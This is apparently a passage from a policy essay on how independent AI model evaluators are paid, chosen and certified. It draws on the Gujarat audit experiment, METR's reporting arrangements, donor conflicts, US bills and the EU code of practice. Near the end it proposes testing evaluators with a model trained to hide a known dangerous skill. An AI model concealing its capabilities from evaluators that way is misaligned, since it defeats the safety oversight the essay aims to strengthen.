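The experiment can't show which part of the system mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and rechecks all began together, and the fee was almost double what plants usually paid. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have caused the rise.

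Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. An auditor whose work wasn't rechecked could take the higher fee and a bribe as well, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't assigned at random. An AI fund that copied only the central payment would therefore be relying on an arrangement the experiment didn't test.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than a model's dangerous skills. The colleges measured the same chemicals in the same places with the same methods. Rerunning a virology test wouldn't show whether the test measured the right skill, and giving evaluators a bonus for matching the rerun could discourage them from trying unusual prompts that draw out better performance.

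### Evaluators who take no money from developers

METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It still needs their permission to see anything that isn't public, so it can lose work as easily as a paid evaluator can.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which confidential information it could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes after hearing their comments.

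Until a company had approved the release of its confidential information, it could withdraw without the public ever knowing it had taken part, even after reading a damaging private report. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. If the companies with the worst results are most likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is.

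METR also allowed companies to redact or anonymise their confidential information, and disclosed a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". That dependence influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and made it slower to contest redactions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

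Dropping a weak claim of little relevance is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. The lack of comparisons between companies is a greater loss. If readers could see which company monitored its AI agents least carefully, that company would have a reason to improve, but it might also refuse to take part next time. METR's openness about these compromises helps readers judge the report, but they still can't know what a less dependent evaluator would have written.

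### Donors with stakes in AI

Evaluators that refuse developers' fees have to find money elsewhere. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that philanthropy has provided some of it but is unpredictable and too small to support a larger field.

Bak-Coleman objects to the source of that philanthropy. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which support organisations that call themselves independent evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if evaluators of oil companies were funded through a charity with similar ties. METR's own conflict policy includes a suitable test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

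METR states that it takes no money from frontier companies, but this does not rule out money from donors who own part of one. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees of AI companies have sold their shares. Either step would reduce the personal gain from a favourable report. Bak-Coleman responds that the problem is the structure, whatever the individuals intend, and that the public has to be able to trust that structure.

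Evaluators' personal ties have also drawn criticism. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. As with METR's other social ties, this is a reason to hire such people, but not to assign them to every case.

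Donors could influence an evaluator's findings in either direction. A donor with a large stake in a developer loses money if a bad report lowers the company's value, but many of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and they may welcome alarming findings. Some critics therefore attack the same evaluators for being close to the companies and for belonging to the effective altruism movement, which is known for its concern about AI risk. Bak-Coleman traces the connections but does not identify any finding that a donor changed. Grants paid several years in advance would make such pressure harder to apply, and evaluators could publish their main donors' stakes in AI companies alongside their own.

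### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would cover five laboratory trials like Active Site's. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it.

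If contributions are voluntary, the companies can still stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, but the board will eventually need more, and it has no other funder. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that compels AI companies to pay, much as American law makes listed companies fund the body that oversees their auditors.

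In their plan, a separately governed administrator would assign the work by rotation or competition. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

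Suppose only three organisations are qualified to test for dangerous virology skills. If one of them is lenient, a developer free to choose can hire it every time, whereas a random draw would select it only a third of the time. Random selection doesn't help if all three are equally lenient because their staff share the developer's outlook or hope to work there.

Conflicts of interest further reduce the number of eligible organisations. One may have helped the developer write its own tests, and another may have a senior employee who is discussing a job with the developer. The table uses an assumed 50% chance that each organisation has a disqualifying tie to the developer, independent of the others.

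| Qualified organisations | None left to choose | Exactly one left | Two or more left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

With three organisations, half the time the fund has only one without ties to choose from, and no other to recheck its work. Even when there is a second, the two may soon swap roles, so each has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment avoided this by using engineering colleges that never audited the plants in question to do the rechecks. It also had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered than it needed.

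The threat of losing future work is also weaker in a small field. Gujarat's regulator could disbar a dishonest auditor and lose little capacity, but an AI fund with three evaluators would lose a third of its capacity by disbarring one, and the evaluators would know this.

A fund could still help by paying all three properly, so that none of them would depend on a developer's fee. It could also pay people from neighbouring fields to repeat the tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the money for training and for new evaluators, which in virology might help more than any method of choosing among existing ones.

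### What American laws require

Kalkar and colleagues list several American laws and bills that would formalise outside evaluation. Many of them use the term "independent verification organisation" for an outside evaluator that has a government licence or designation.

| Law or bill | Status | Main requirement | Who approves the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Would-be verification organisations need a state designation by 2028 | Government Operations Agency |
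| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No agency specified |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | The largest frontier developers would need an assessment every six months | Department of Commerce |

California's law requires evaluators to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods to earn a designation, but no developer has to use a designated evaluator, so one could have no model to test. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

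Illinois does the reverse and requires developers to have the audit, which covers catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but no agency approves them in advance, so disputes over those terms may arise only after an audit has begun. Even a financially independent auditor could worry about losing a developer's cooperation.

The FRONTIER AI Act would license evaluators and make assessments compulsory. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop evaluation standards, which the Commerce Department could use to judge applicants for licenses. But the bill, like the Illinois law, focuses on catastrophic risk, so neither would help much if someone wanted an independent test of how well a model understands Basque.

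A legal duty to undergo an audit doesn't determine how much the auditor may see. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators list in advance the evidence they need, and that an arbitrator with binding authority settle any dispute. An evaluator who still couldn't get the evidence could report that there wasn't enough to reach a conclusion. Developers would then gain much less by refusing access, because withholding evidence could no longer earn them a pass.

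### When a developer finds no evaluator in Europe

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to follow them. Signing is voluntary, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers that sign are presumed to comply with the Act. Many had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to testing them internally. The outsiders must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The code doesn't define how much income from one developer counts as dependence. A firm that earns most of its income from the developer would presumably fail, but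 one with a single small contract might be acceptable.

The code also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' private questions, or the model's answers to them, without the evaluators' express permission. As with a private contract, evaluators would find it hard to check that developers comply.

The rule on outside evaluation has two exceptions. One covers models that are similar to, or safer than, a model whose risks are already known to be acceptable. The other applies when a developer searches for a qualified independent evaluator but can't appoint one. The developer must have started searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

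The developer can therefore release the model without an outside evaluation. If its own tests put the danger just below its limit, it ought to respond to the added uncertainty with more safeguards or a delay. But the developer sets the limit and estimates the uncertainty itself, and an outside evaluator might have questioned both. The exception is sensible for a field where no expert is available, but a developer that preferred not to find one could abuse it by offering poor terms.

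No developer seems to have said publicly that it has used this exception, but that isn't strong evidence that nobody has, because Appendix 3.5 doesn't require a public announcement. Developers describe their external evaluations in a report that they must submit to the EU's AI Office before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The EU could also require a public notice, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration must publish for its waivers, so that other evaluators could challenge a developer that hadn't looked hard enough for them.

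The shortage could get worse as more governments require evaluations. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter expected it to cover about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. If 15 developers each needed two assessments a year, as the FRONTIER AI Act would require of the largest ones, three evaluators would have to do ten each. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so one team at each evaluator would spend 40 weeks a year on a single type of risk.

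### Training and certifying more evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues say that no institution yet exists to certify AI evaluators and that nobody has agreed on the criteria. They propose a professional certificate modelled on those for privacy specialists, one of which must be renewed every two years. Evaluators would qualify for particular kinds of work, so a certificate in cyber evaluation wouldn't qualify someone to judge a virology test. If no single organisation had all the necessary skills, several could work together, with one responsible for the result.

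Certification could also produce evidence that the field lacks. Kalkar and colleagues want examiners to slip simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as forensic laboratories can do with their analysts. An examiner might give an evaluator a model trained to hide a known dangerous skill, then see whether the evaluator found and reported it. Repeating this test many times would give a direct estimate of DeAngelo's product. The test would need a developer's help, and the evaluator would have to believe that the case was real.

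An exam can't quickly increase the number of virologists. The EU code's examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation teams include a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. Someone who began that work in December 2026 would have three years' experience at the end of 2029, long after the Illinois audits are due to start. Teaching elicitation and test design to people who already know virology would be faster. Higher pay can attract some of them, though hiring alone doesn't add to the total number of experts. The chairs of the EU chapter credit higher pay and active headhunting for the UK institute's success in hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

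Kalkar and colleagues give no cost or timetable for training, but a rough calculation suggests that money may not be the main obstacle. Paying 15 virologists $150,000 each to spend a year learning to evaluate models would cost $2.25 million in salaries, less than a quarter of the smallest contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's fund. Keeping the virologists might be harder than paying to train them. If a fifth of those remaining left to join developers each year, about eight of the 15 would still be evaluators after three years.
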